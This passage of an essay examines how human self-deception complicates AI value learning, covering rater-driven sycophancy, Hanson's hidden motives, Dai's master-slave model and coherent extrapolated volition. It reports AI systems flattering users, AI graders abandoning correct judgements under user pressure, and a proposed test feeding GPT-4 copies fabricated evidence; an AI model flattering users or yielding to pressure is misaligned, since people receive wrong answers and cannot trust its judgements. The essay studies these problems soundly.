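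Written principles can correct what raters reward. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when users' feedback was helping to make GPT-4o more sycophantic. People writing a general rule can consider whether flattery is good for users when they have no business plan of their own to defend and nobody is flattering them. But principles are still stated preferences, so if people overstate how much they care about fairness, their rules may overstate it too.

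An AI grader also has to interpret the principle. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness scheme rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the social harmony scheme rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

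They then trained copies of a small model with these schemes, and other copies with schemes that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained towards the 20 values wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. For 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. Still, words that almost everyone approves of can bias a grader.

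Wu's experiment with AI judges points to a different weakness. Wu asked 15 models to choose between answers, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The test was easier than the human one because the models could look back at their earlier replies. When those replies gave a choice without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

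Open pressure worked much better than a false claim. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but called the other answer much better and urged the model to reconsider, the typical model switched its answer 91% of the time. This result covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error spoiled the test for two. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a company running its own graders has no reason to argue with them. But a grader might respond to similar pressure when it reads a conversation in which the user insists on being right.

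### Better ways to collect judgements

Asking raters to judge some items twice would catch the person who scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset to keep the cost down. They could not predict from people's background or personality who would be inconsistent, so developers can't screen for it in advance. Repetition also won't catch a rater who consistently prefers praise. Discarding inconsistent raters changed the verdict on nearly a fifth of the requests above, so a developer who does this is partly deciding whose values count.

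Stated criteria could help to separate raters' enjoyment of an answer from their judgement of it. A developer could ask which answer is more accurate, which is kinder and which the rater would want a friend to receive, instead of asking only which is better. A rater who enjoys praise might then admit that a critical answer is more accurate than a flattering one. The criteria need careful wording, since some people take "helpful" to mean informative and others comforting. Even with clear wording, a rater who is consistently wrong about her own reasons may give the flattering answer high marks for accuracy.

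Shapira and colleagues suggest using raters who didn't write the question, because they would be less likely to share the user's mistake. This is probably the simplest protection against answers that flatter a particular person. The researchers present it as a conjecture, however, and the comparison between Chatbot Arena and the other collections supports it only indirectly. Separate raters won't help much with mistakes that most people share, such as overrating how generous people like themselves are.

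Another of their remedies subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement

Here agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the claim and 0 if it doesn't. In the business plan example, flattering answers received 0.5 too much reward, so a λ of 0.5 would keep flattery at its original 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse while changing the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested the full method, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty depends on knowing which claims are false. Developers can look up many facts, but they can't look up whether the donor is right that her generosity is what counts.

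Delaying the judgement might let the pleasure of praise wear off. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A company could ask the man about his advice a week later, after he has shown the plan to a bank. That is sensible, but the admission isn't evidence that later ratings are more accurate. Memories can also become less accurate during the delay, and the people who misremembered their selfish gifts did so within a few minutes.

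Ratings of outcomes rely less on self-knowledge. Developers can observe whether a business survives, although luck plays a large part and they may have to wait years. If an AI system advised a donor to switch charities, she might rate the advice poorly that evening, even if the new charity went on to vaccinate twice as many children. Counting vaccinations would correct her rating, but someone would first have to decide to measure vaccinations rather than how she feels about her giving.

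## Whether hidden motives count as human values

Suppose researchers have run every experiment they can think of on the donor, and all agree that she sincerely wants to help the poor but also, without knowing it, wants people to admire her. An AI system could spend her money on vaccinating 100 children without anyone ever hearing about her gift, or on vaccinating 70 and putting her name on the wall of a clinic that her friends support. She would choose the first plan and mean it if the system asked her, but she would probably end up with the second if it left her alone. More facts about her psychology won't settle which plan the system should carry out.

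### An agent with two parts

*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, by Wei Dai, describes a simple agent as a test for proposals to extract people's preferences and make them consistent. The agent has an unconscious part, the "master", and a conscious part, the "slave". The unconscious part always wants health, sex, status and power. It can influence what the agent does only indirectly, by giving the conscious part pleasure and pain and by changing what it cares about. The conscious part makes the decisions and does the talking. It wants pleasure, dislikes pain, and cares about whatever else the unconscious part has made it care about, without knowing where those interests came from.

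Dai's example is a number theorist. The unconscious part of his mind made him obsessed with mathematics because a good mathematician can win status. He suddenly comes to see abstract mathematics as a waste of time and decides to go into politics and philanthropy, unaware that his interests changed because the new career offers more status and power. Dai had the philosopher Bertrand Russell in mind, and later reported feeling much more empathy with people who give up their old interests for a cause.

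Such an agent resembles a person in several ways. It can honestly say that it studies mathematics for its own sake, because the part that speaks is unaware of the wish for status. It can say just as honestly that it wants power only to help others, then lose interest in helping them once its power is secure. It enjoys pleasure but would refuse to spend its life with a wire in its brain delivering pleasure, and couldn't quite explain why. The unconscious part has made the idea repellent because someone in that state has little chance of sex, status or power. Because many activities can bring status, the agent could care about anything from abstract art to model trains.

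The model's resemblance to humans is weak evidence at best, since Dai built it to have human-like features, and the model leaves out weakness of will. One commenter doubted that a status-seeking mind would choose mathematics, because far more people work hard at it than gain status from it. The commenter thought it more likely that people tend to become absorbed in whatever their society encourages, and argued that torture wouldn't hurt if an unconscious part of the mind could switch pain off whenever that served its goals.

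Dai saw three possible answers to the question of whose preferences an AI should extract. One is to treat the agent as a whole, in which case status and power are the real goals and number theory is a means to them. An argument for this answer is that every mind contains routines with small goals of their own. A chess program may have a routine that sorts moves, but nobody thinks sorting moves is the program's real goal. On this view, the donor's wish to help the poor is a routine that wins her esteem, so the AI should serve her desire for esteem by putting her name on the wall.

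The AI could instead serve only the conscious part, which is presumably the only part with experiences and runs the agent's life from day to day. The conscious part could even prevail by building an altruistic AI and switching it on before the unconscious part could delete the altruism. But the conscious part's interests change. An AI would support number theory if it recorded the mathematician's values before his revelation, but would support his campaign if it recorded them a year later. Dai thought it seemed wrong for so much to depend on when the values were recorded.

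The third answer is a compromise between the two parts. Dai attributed this answer to Hanson but admitted that he didn't understand the reasons for it.

### Is the hidden part a mind?

Several commenters thought Dai had misidentified the master. One said the master was evolution and the slave was the whole brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, agreed that evolution shaped our desires but denied that anything with coherent goals is now in charge of them. He wrote that people are "slaves with dead masters", pushed around by influences that often make little sense outside the conditions our ancestors lived in. He felt no sympathy for the master and saw no need to treat it as a person, although he thought removing its influence was as impossible as removing the cerebellum.

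Isaac Newton gained enormous status and had no children. Mathematics therefore served him very well if his hidden aim was to satisfy a status-seeking part of his mind, but failed completely if the aim was reproduction, which evolution selects for.

Dai replied that he meant the unconscious parts of a living brain, and asked what else could be changing the agent's interests in such an apparently purposeful way. This is partly a factual question. If people's interests shift towards whatever brings status now, including things no ancestor encountered, something in their heads must be keeping track of status. If they respond only to cues that once brought status but no longer do, there may be no hidden motive for an AI to serve. In the Munich experiment, people became more confident when they could earn money by persuading someone, which shows that some part of the mind responds to present incentives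 but falls well short of showing that it is a second agent with lasting goals.

Hanson similarly distinguishes distal motives, which explain why evolution or culture would have shaped a behaviour, from proximate motives, which are the plans in a person's head. In *Hidden Motives*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he said that *The Elephant in the Brain* is mostly about distal motives. Callard answered that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but that she learns nothing about her own desires from knowing this, because what she wants feels so different. Many people also want sex without wanting children.

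Hanson replied that distal explanations account for details that people's own explanations miss, and that they can guide action. He sees medicine largely as a show of caring, so when someone is ill he worries less about getting them an appointment today and concentrates on reassuring them. This may be good advice, but it works because he already wants to look after people, and he hasn't adopted evolution's goals. An AI system likewise has no reason to serve a goal that explains the donor's behaviour but that no part of her has. Her wish for esteem is a serious candidate for one of her values only if it is a motive in her own mind.

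### The drinker who says he wants to stop

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks behaviour reveals what people really want. In a 2007 Econlib post, he imagines a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. People pity the man if he calls himself a fool, but are horrified if he says he likes whiskey better than his family. He can keep drinking either way, so we should expect him to say he wants to change whether or not it's true.

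Caplan proposed a test using stickK.com, which some Yale academics were about to launch. The company would let people sign contracts to lose money if they missed a goal, such as losing weight. Caplan predicted that it would stay small, because most people who say they want to change don't really want to. In 2014, he reported on Econlib that users had put about $17 million at stake and that the company took credit for 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked. He called this impressive for a start-up but an "abject failure" by national standards. He also asked how much smokers can care about quitting if they won't take a weekly cheek swab to keep themselves honest.

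But a sincere person may have good reason to refuse such a contract, as one reader of the first post argued. Suppose quitting is worth $5,000 to a smoker who has a 20% chance of managing it alone. A contract that costs her $1,000 if she fails would raise her chance to 30%. The extra chance is worth $500 to her, but she would pay an average of $700 in penalties, so she should turn it down. Another reader mentioned Weight Watchers, a large international company whose members pay to follow a system and step on a scale in front of one another. Low demand for one kind of contract is therefore weak evidence that people don't want to change.

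Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, once found Caplan's theory plausible, but *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009) explains why he came to think it meaningless. He writes that his conscious mind doesn't scheme to look hard-working while secretly preferring to browse the internet. He had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. Dieters don't cheerfully eat cupcakes when they are alone, or if they do, they feel guilty.

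Suppose the drinker is sincere. On what Alexander calls the naive theory, he really wants to stop, but something unconscious hijacks his actions. On the cynical theory, he really wants to drink, but his conscious mind hijacks his thoughts. In both theories, the conscious mind controls what he says and the unconscious mind controls what he does. They differ only over which preference to call real. Alexander suggests that economists lean towards the cynical theory because what people buy is what matters to an economy.

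This equivalence holds only if the drinker is sincere. Caplan's drinker "won't admit" his preference, which suggests that he knows about it and is lying. If so, his conscious mind also prefers whiskey, and the cynic is right. Evidence can help show whether a drinker is sincere, but once everyone agrees that he is, Alexander's point holds, and observing more of his drinking will not show which preference is the real one.

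A gap between words and actions doesn't always mean that someone has conflicting preferences. Alexander describes a wealthy environmentalist who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but won't give up her SUV. A commenter argued that she can consistently want the tax and keep the car, because her car makes no noticeable difference to the environment, whereas a tax would change what everyone does.

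### Three reasons to side with the conscious part

Alexander ended his post by siding with the conscious mind because it is "potentially rational, informed by morality, and qualia-laden" (it has felt experiences). Another reason to side with it is that only the conscious mind can speak.

1. The conscious part reasons, including about right and wrong.
2. The conscious part feels.
3. The conscious part can answer for itself.

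So an AI should serve its values and not those of the unconscious part.

Hanson objected in the comments that Alexander had assumed what he needed to prove. Hanson asked why an unconscious mind couldn't be rational, moral or capable of feeling, and why those features should decide the matter.

On the first premise, Alexander replied that he knows there are no ghosts, yet part of him still wants to flee a haunted house. He has obsessive-compulsive disorder and sometimes feels an urge to close a door 82 times. He also instinctively values a photogenic American above a starving Ethiopian, but rejects that preference on reflection. Hanson answered that Alexander was relying on his conscious mind to judge itself, and that he needed evidence about both parts of his mind to compare them. Alexander thought anyone could use this reply to dismiss any argument, including the argument for evolution.

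Alexander is right that people have nothing to reason with except their reason. But his examples all show the unconscious at its worst, and conscious reasoning can go badly wrong too. One commenter imagined a concentration camp guard who wants to kill as few people as possible and tells his superiors that he is easily distracted. That guard is lying, but another might sincerely believe in his orders and keep finding that he has let prisoners slip away. The second guard's hidden reluctance would be a far better guide than his conscious values. Conscious values do have the advantage that argument can change them. Someone might persuade the guard that his orders are evil, but nobody can argue away an urge to close a door.

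Alexander supported the second premise partly by definition, since he counts any experience he has as part of his conscious mind. He wrote that he feels lust but that the lust itself doesn't feel anything. Hanson pointed out that being unaware of experiences elsewhere in one's brain doesn't prove there are none, and Dai wondered whether the master might be conscious but unable to speak. Nobody can rule this out, but Alexander saw no positive reason to believe it.

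Relying on feelings also raises a more practical difficulty. In Dai's model, the conscious part wants pleasure, and the unconscious part provides it as a reward for gaining status. If the donor feels flat after every anonymous gift but happy when people thank her, her conscious life goes better with some recognition. An AI that cared only about her conscious part would still have a reason to get her thanked.

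The third premise matters because the conscious part can explain itself, correct a misunderstanding and refuse an offer. But it may give more than one answer about its goals. A post by Hanson, which Arjun Panickssery reproduces in the collection *Our Thinking*, discusses three psychological studies of how people describe their goals. When rating a list of goals, people claimed to care about others as much as themselves, but when they talked about their lives in their own words, their goals were mostly about themselves. Participants in one study called the selfish account more realistic and the moral account more idealistic.

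The conscious part can also change its mind without a hidden motive interfering. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate policies that nudge people towards better choices, divide a person into a far-sighted Planner and a short-sighted Doer. Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues point out in *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* that this division assumes the Planner's judgement keeps its authority even when the person consciously chooses to ignore it. For example, a woman who happily orders dessert may have decided that her diet was too strict.

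These findings make it harder to tell what someone endorses, but they don't support counting hidden motives as human values. People who call their selfish goals realistic are describing how they live, and they may still want an AI that acts for them to follow their idealistic goals.

### Values adopted for show

Hanson has a deeper objection to trusting the conscious part. *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* compares it to a company's public relations department, which finds high-minded explanations for decisions that others make for profit. The department has some influence because it can warn the boss that a plan will look bad, but it doesn't run the company. *More On Evolved Values* adds that we should expect such a "press secretary" to hold values that make a good impression and show which allies it supports, more than values that guide decisions.

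If he is right, an AI that asked people what they value would collect answers meant to make them look good. Those values might also disappear when people no longer needed them. Dai's agent is altruistic while it needs supporters and stops once it is powerful. A capable AI could itself cause this change. If it planned around a woman's generosity and then made her rich and safe, she would have less need of anyone's good opinion and so less reason to be generous.

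This objection makes two claims, one about where values come from and one about how long they last. The first is weaker. A man who makes a promise to impress a crowd still has to keep it. One of Dai's commenters observed that people who fall in love partly by accident don't usually conclude that their love is fake. Hanson himself told Callard that a class in classical music can change what someone values even if she had hidden motives for signing up.

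Yudkowsky made the same reply to Hanson directly. He accepted that his mind is a large system with many pressures in it, and that he may be wrong about the causes of some of his actions, but he denied that this made his ideals any less his. He wrote, "[H]aving made my decision, I now need to enforce it." Hanson answered that he advises people to accept that their motives are less ideal than they wish. Both could be right, since Yudkowsky is describing how he has resolved to respond to the kind of motives Hanson describes.

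There is some evidence that professed ideals affect behaviour, and they would hardly count as ideals if they never did. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Hypocrisy Trap*, showing people the contradictions between their words and actions can make them more likely to practise what they preach, provided it is done supportively. Part of this effect may be embarrassment, so the people who misremembered their selfish gifts are better evidence that stated standards matter to those who hold them.

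The claim that such values won't last is harder to answer. If the donor would stop caring about the poor once she was secure, that is already true of her now, whatever first made her generous. She could ask the AI to hold her to her present values, as Yudkowsky wants to enforce his. But freezing people's values doesn't always benefit them. One of Dai's commenters imagined a boy who loves sweets and video games and thinks girls are disgusting, and who would stay that way forever if an AI protected his conscious values from change. Another replied that growing up had been a disaster, "tantamount to death", for the values he held 15 years earlier.

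When a number theorist leaves mathematics for politics, it may help to ask what caused the change. If he would have gone into politics even if it had brought him no status, he probably learned something about what matters. If he would have stayed in mathematics without that reward, his earlier self could reasonably object to the change.

### A compromise between the parts

Hanson told Alexander that he had never argued for always siding with the unconscious. He wrote that sometimes the conscious goals are best, and sometimes the unconscious does what is best while the conscious mind makes excuses for it. He wanted the parts of the mind to make peace, and complained that the people he had argued with at a recent meetup all preferred "vigilant internal war".

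In his reply to Dai, he explains that the conscious part suffers because it can't foresee when its interests will change, while the unconscious part is slow and imprecise in changing them. Both would do better if the conscious part's values were closer to the unconscious part's goals and so needed fewer changes. The mathematician might admit that he enjoys recognition and look for problems that are both interesting and famous. For the donor, the system might find a third plan in which 98 children are vaccinated and her name appears in the charity's annual report. The poor would lose very little, and she might keep giving for longer.

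A compromise is harder when gaining recognition means 30 fewer vaccinations, because the system has to decide how much weight each motive deserves. It might weight them by how much of her behaviour they explain. But Hanson said in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)* that "well over 90 percent" of behaviour in a rich society comes down to some kind of signalling. On that figure, a compromise would serve almost nothing except her image. The experiments on wilful ignorance suggest a much smaller share, but even an accurate percentage would only measure how strong a motive is, and a strong motive may not deserve priority. Hanson also noted that hypocrisy helps people win friends and allies, so someone who brought her professed values closer to her real motives would lose some of that benefit.

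Alexander doubted that he could owe his unconscious a fair deal, any more than he could owe one to a kidney. But he accepted that working with it might serve his conscious goals better than fighting it. He and Hanson therefore disagree less in practice than it seems. Both could recommend the annual report, Hanson because it is a fair settlement and Alexander because it keeps the donor giving.

Dai asked Hanson what should happen if the conscious part of the mind could take over completely by building a powerful AI with values of its choosing, and whether it would have any duty to respect the unconscious part's wishes. Hanson found it hard to imagine either part working without the other, and said he had no reliable opinions about a complete redesign of the mind. Avoiding a fight is a good reason to compromise only while a fight would be damaging. In Dai's case the conscious part would no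 longer need the unconscious part's cooperation, so a compromise would need a moral defence, which Hanson didn't offer.

### Perhaps there is no fact to find

Another of Dai's commenters, Mitchell Porter, rejected the question. He argued that a complete physical description of the world would include no preferences or goals, so attributing them to a brain is always interpretation. Dai replied that a programmer can turn a set of goals into a physical object by building an AI that pursues them, so in principle one could work backwards from the object to the goals. But people pursue their goals imperfectly, and Dai admitted that one would then need a theory of which behaviour counts as a flaw. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that a person's goals cannot be inferred from behaviour without assumptions about how that person falls short of rationality.

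That doesn't make every interpretation equally good. Another commenter gave the example of a thermostat, which acts to bring the temperature to a set level. Describing it as having a target explains its behavior far better than describing it as trying to freeze the house. People are much harder to describe this way. Kurzban, who doubts that there is a single self, gives the example of one system that likes cheeseburgers and another that likes being healthy. He still thinks we should hold people accountable for hypocrisy.

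Even people's conscious values may be imprecise. In another post in *Our Thinking*, Hanson suggests that people know surprisingly little about how much they value things like love, because they treat such things as sacred and avoid looking at them closely enough to compare them with anything else. The donor may not know how many vaccinations a little gratitude is worth to them.

If there is no fact about which values are real, neither hidden motives nor endorsed values can be called the real ones. Caplan can't say that the drinker *really* prefers whiskey, and Dai's first answer can't treat status as the agent's true goal. A developer still has to decide what the AI will do, and some reasons for following endorsed values don't depend on their being more real. The donor can object to a plan she doesn't endorse, and she has to live with the result. One commenter told Dai that the conscious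 part can give the other part's wishes as much weight as it chooses. A system that followed the donor's endorsed values would vaccinate the 100 children unless she learned about her wish for recognition and decided it was worth paying for.

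## Working out what people would want on reflection

The donor from the first section has never opened the report on her charity or checked her bank records to see when she gives. A system acting for her could estimate what she would want if she had done both and taken time to think. This method, called extrapolation, looks well suited to handling self-deception because it doesn't treat her present account of herself as final.

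### Ideal advisers

Philosophers worked on this idea before AI researchers did. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended extrapolation because people seem not to know their own values. They place it among "ideal preference" or "full information" theories, which Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and others have defended. Roughly, these theories hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.

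Railton imagines a fully informed version of a person advising that person as he is now. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the ordinary Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even though he doesn't want them. Similarly, a donor who knew everything about charities would not need a guide to them, but she would want her less informed self to read one.

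People also have desires about their own desires. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. Extrapolating her values means asking what she would want if she had more information and more of the desires she wants to have. They hope this would remove contradictions among each person's desires and bring different people's desires closer together. For example, if Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, their desires may converge if both learn that neither exists.

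### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied similar thinking to a very powerful AI acting for all of humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew better his "volition".

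To estimate humanity's volition, the AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, and were more like the people they wish they were. It would also model how they would influence one another over the years, since nobody forms their values alone. It would leave out any desire that a person wouldn't want counted.

Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust a prediction of what a person would want on reflection. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when a man would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't.

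The extrapolation is "coherent" where many people's volitions agree strongly, with little muddle or spread, and without strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If people's volitions proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop without doing damage.

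He had changed his mind about some of this by the final version of the text. He moved most of the rules about agreement to a possible later arrangement, and treated extrapolation as a first step for finding out what people would want to replace it with.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, which involves self-deception, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

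Hardly anyone would want the AI to side with Fred's hatred. The donor's wish for esteem is less clear-cut, because it does little harm and may keep her giving. Yudkowsky's AI would determine whether she wants that wish to count before working out what her extrapolated self would choose. Unless the AI also extrapolated her answer to the first question, she would be deciding whether the wish should count before she knew how much of her giving was due to it.

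### Does knowing more remove self-deception?

The hope that extrapolation can deal with self-deception rests on an argument like this:

1. Self-deception is a kind of false belief.
2. Extrapolation replaces false beliefs with true ones.
3. So extrapolation removes self-deception and leaves the person's real values.

The argument works well for some mistakes. Someone who remembers giving more than she did could check the figures, and students who had overrated themselves after cheating predicted their scores more accurately after seeing their real results. The argument works less well when the bias affects what people care about.

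In Konow's experiment, people who had kept extra money for higher-paid work later favoured a higher-paid stranger. They had no false belief about how many envelopes each person had stuffed. They seem to have adopted a rule of fairness that excused them, and no further fact about envelopes would refute it. The AI could tell them where the rule came from, but they might answer that it is a good rule anyway. Similarly, Dai's number theorist, whose unconscious mind turns him from mathematics to politics, needn't have a false belief about either subject.

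Yudkowsky's AI can handle such cases another way, because it also makes people more like those they wish they were. But the wish may itself be part of their flattering picture of themselves. The donor wishes she gave without thinking about her reputation, but someone who wanted to be admired would say the same. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks why a desire about desires should outrank the desire it is about, when both are only desires. The donor's ability to explain and defend her wish is a reason to give it some priority, but it doesn't show that the wish is free of self-deception.

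The AI also needs a model of the person to start from. Yudkowsky imagined a detailed model of each mind, perhaps based on a complete readout of the brain, which lets his AI discover Fred's hatred. Developers have no such readout, so their model of the donor would come largely from what she has said and written. If that model contains no wish for esteem, the simulated donor could reflect at length without finding one, and would produce a more articulate version of the flattering account the system started with.

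Adding the donor's bank records to the model would help, but the simulated donor's conclusions would then depend on how the system interpreted her larger public gifts.

### Better reasoning or better excuses

Thinking faster won't help if people use the extra ability to defend what they already want to believe. Kahan and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave 1,111 American adults a table of invented results, which showed either whether a skin cream cured a rash or whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately. With the handgun table, their skill helped them much more when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided.

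Other researchers have not been able to reproduce this pattern. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that people's politics biased how they read the data, but did not find that the bias was stronger in more numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for the effect in a large sample chosen to represent the American public and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

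The evidence that better reasoners are more partisan is therefore weak. But if reasoning ability is not associated with partisan reasoning, an AI that only made the simulated donor smarter would leave her bias unchanged.

Ballarini and Sloman found that when they made participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose the correct interpretation, even if it contradicted their beliefs. This is a single result, but it suggests that how people are told to reflect may matter more than how clever they are.

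### When the value goes with the belief

If the extrapolation does correct the donor's beliefs, it may also remove some values that rested on her mistaken ones. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. Many people would call this an improvement. They may be less sure about Johnny and Abir, who could say that the extrapolation had made them agree by removing what mattered most to each.

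The donor's concern for the poor may depend partly on her belief that she is generous. If she learns that she gives $100 in company and $20 alone, she may resolve to become as generous as she thought she was, or she may decide that she never really cared and stop giving. It would be odd to say that indifference had been her real value all along, because her belief that she was generous, though partly false, made her more generous than she would otherwise have been.

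### Two orders of reflection

Her response may depend on what she learns first. In this example, which uses invented numbers, her concern for the poor starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. She will read both a report showing that her charity's programmes don't work and bank records showing how much an audience affects her.

The records embarrass her and lower her concern by 0.2 each time she reads them. If her concern is at least 0.4 when she reads the report, she thinks of the children who went without vaccines and looks for a better charity, and her concern rises by 0.2. If it is below 0.4, she decides that giving is pointless, and her concern falls by 0.2.

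| Order | Concern at the start | After the first document | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, then records | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Records, then report | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both versions of the donor end up with the same facts. One sets up an anonymous monthly payment to a better charity and says she began giving because people were watching but continues for the children. The other has stopped giving and says she is finally being honest with herself. Each could defend her conclusion and might think she had read the documents in the right order. The example assumes only that a fact can affect people differently depending on how they already feel.

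The choice of what to read raises the same problem. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now considers it brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. It isn't clear whether a fully informed version of her should have read it.

Training in careful thought doesn't seem to stop people's moral judgements from depending on the order in which they read cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people from a runaway trolley means that one other person dies. Order affected the philosophers no less than other academics, and making them pause and consider different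 versions of a case didn't reduce the effect. But these were quick judgements about imaginary cases, and years of reflection might cancel such effects out or let them build up.

Yudkowsky would count the donor's two endings as spread, and the AI he proposes would leave the decision to her. This is cautious, but if most of what people value depends on the order in which they learn things, the extrapolation will leave most decisions open.

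### What happens when people reflect

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with those of trained tasters (average correlation 0.55). The ratings of students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with those of the trained tasters (0.11). Wilson and Schooler proposed that people who look for reasons pick the ones that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit.

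A student's own later satisfaction is a better measure of what they enjoy than expert opinion. In a 1993 experiment by Wilson, Schooler and others, people chose a poster to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons tended to choose different kinds of posters from those who had not, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later.

McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, again found that giving reasons worsened people's judgements of advertisements, but also found that it improved their estimates of uncertain quantities. Analysing reasons seems to do harm when a preference is hard to put into words, and to help when a problem is best solved step by step. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, a table had already put every attribute into words, which may be why the renters could pay attention to how they were choosing and still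 report their preferences accurately.

A donor choosing a charity may have to compare vaccination figures and judge how much she cares about each child. Working through the steps should help her compare the figures. If she also has to justify how much she cares, she may settle on whatever answer is easiest to defend.

Extrapolation also assumes that people would drop inconsistent choices if they noticed them. Slovic and Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), using choices that break a standard rule of rational decision-making. Most participants who had broken the rule kept their choices after reading arguments for and against it.

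Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) got a more hopeful result in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke a rule they had accepted. Many revised their choices to fit the rule. Accepting the rule in advance may explain why more of them changed their minds, though some may only have wanted to look consistent.

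The donor couldn't work out how much to give just by trying to be consistent, because she could always give $100, always give $20 or always give some amount in between.

### Rejecting values because of where they came from

Someone who reflects for long enough will probably ask where her values came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine how the answer could affect an AI system's goals. To illustrate the problem, they imagine that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

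According to evolutionary debunking arguments, we have no good reason to trust our values, because natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some philosophers apply this argument to all of morality. Others apply it more selectively. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, for example, think it undermines egoism but not universal benevolence.

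A debunking argument can threaten a value even if nobody is deceiving themselves. A father may know that he cares more about his own children than about other people's, and know why evolution would favour this. He is right about what he values, but the argument could still give him reason to doubt that he should value it. Trivers's theory could support a similar argument against the donor's generosity, because it suggests that people hold generous ideals partly to impress others. But evolution also explains selfishness, so she can't conclude from its influence alone that her selfish motives are the real ones.

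Dale and Saad point out that an AI aimed at people's idealised preferences can't avoid these arguments, because people might accept them on reflection. If a man believes wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief if he knew its evolutionary history, the AI would have to leave that belief out of his idealised values.

Other training methods face the problem too. An AI that had correctly inferred people's values from their behaviour might still abandon them when it met a debunking argument. Human feedback on everyday tasks is unlikely to teach an AI how to respond to such arguments. Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base a high-stakes decision on how an adult with no training in these arguments would react to one. They also warn that an AI might respond acceptably to any single argument but end up with bad values after a series of them. Like the donor, it could reach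 different conclusions depending on what it read and when.

They recommend erring on the side of changing an AI's values too little. People may be able to correct an AI that is too stubborn, whereas one that changes too readily could become dangerous even if it started out safe. They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed.

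As a test, they propose showing three copies of GPT-4, each with a different moral outlook, fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how they evolved. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing. They would not know that the person was imaginary.

Dale and Saad accept that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, for example when driving on a motorway. A parliament is also better at catching a mistake made by one member than a mistake shared by all of them. If all the members learned about human values from people's flattering accounts of themselves, they could agree on something false.

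### Defining values by evolution

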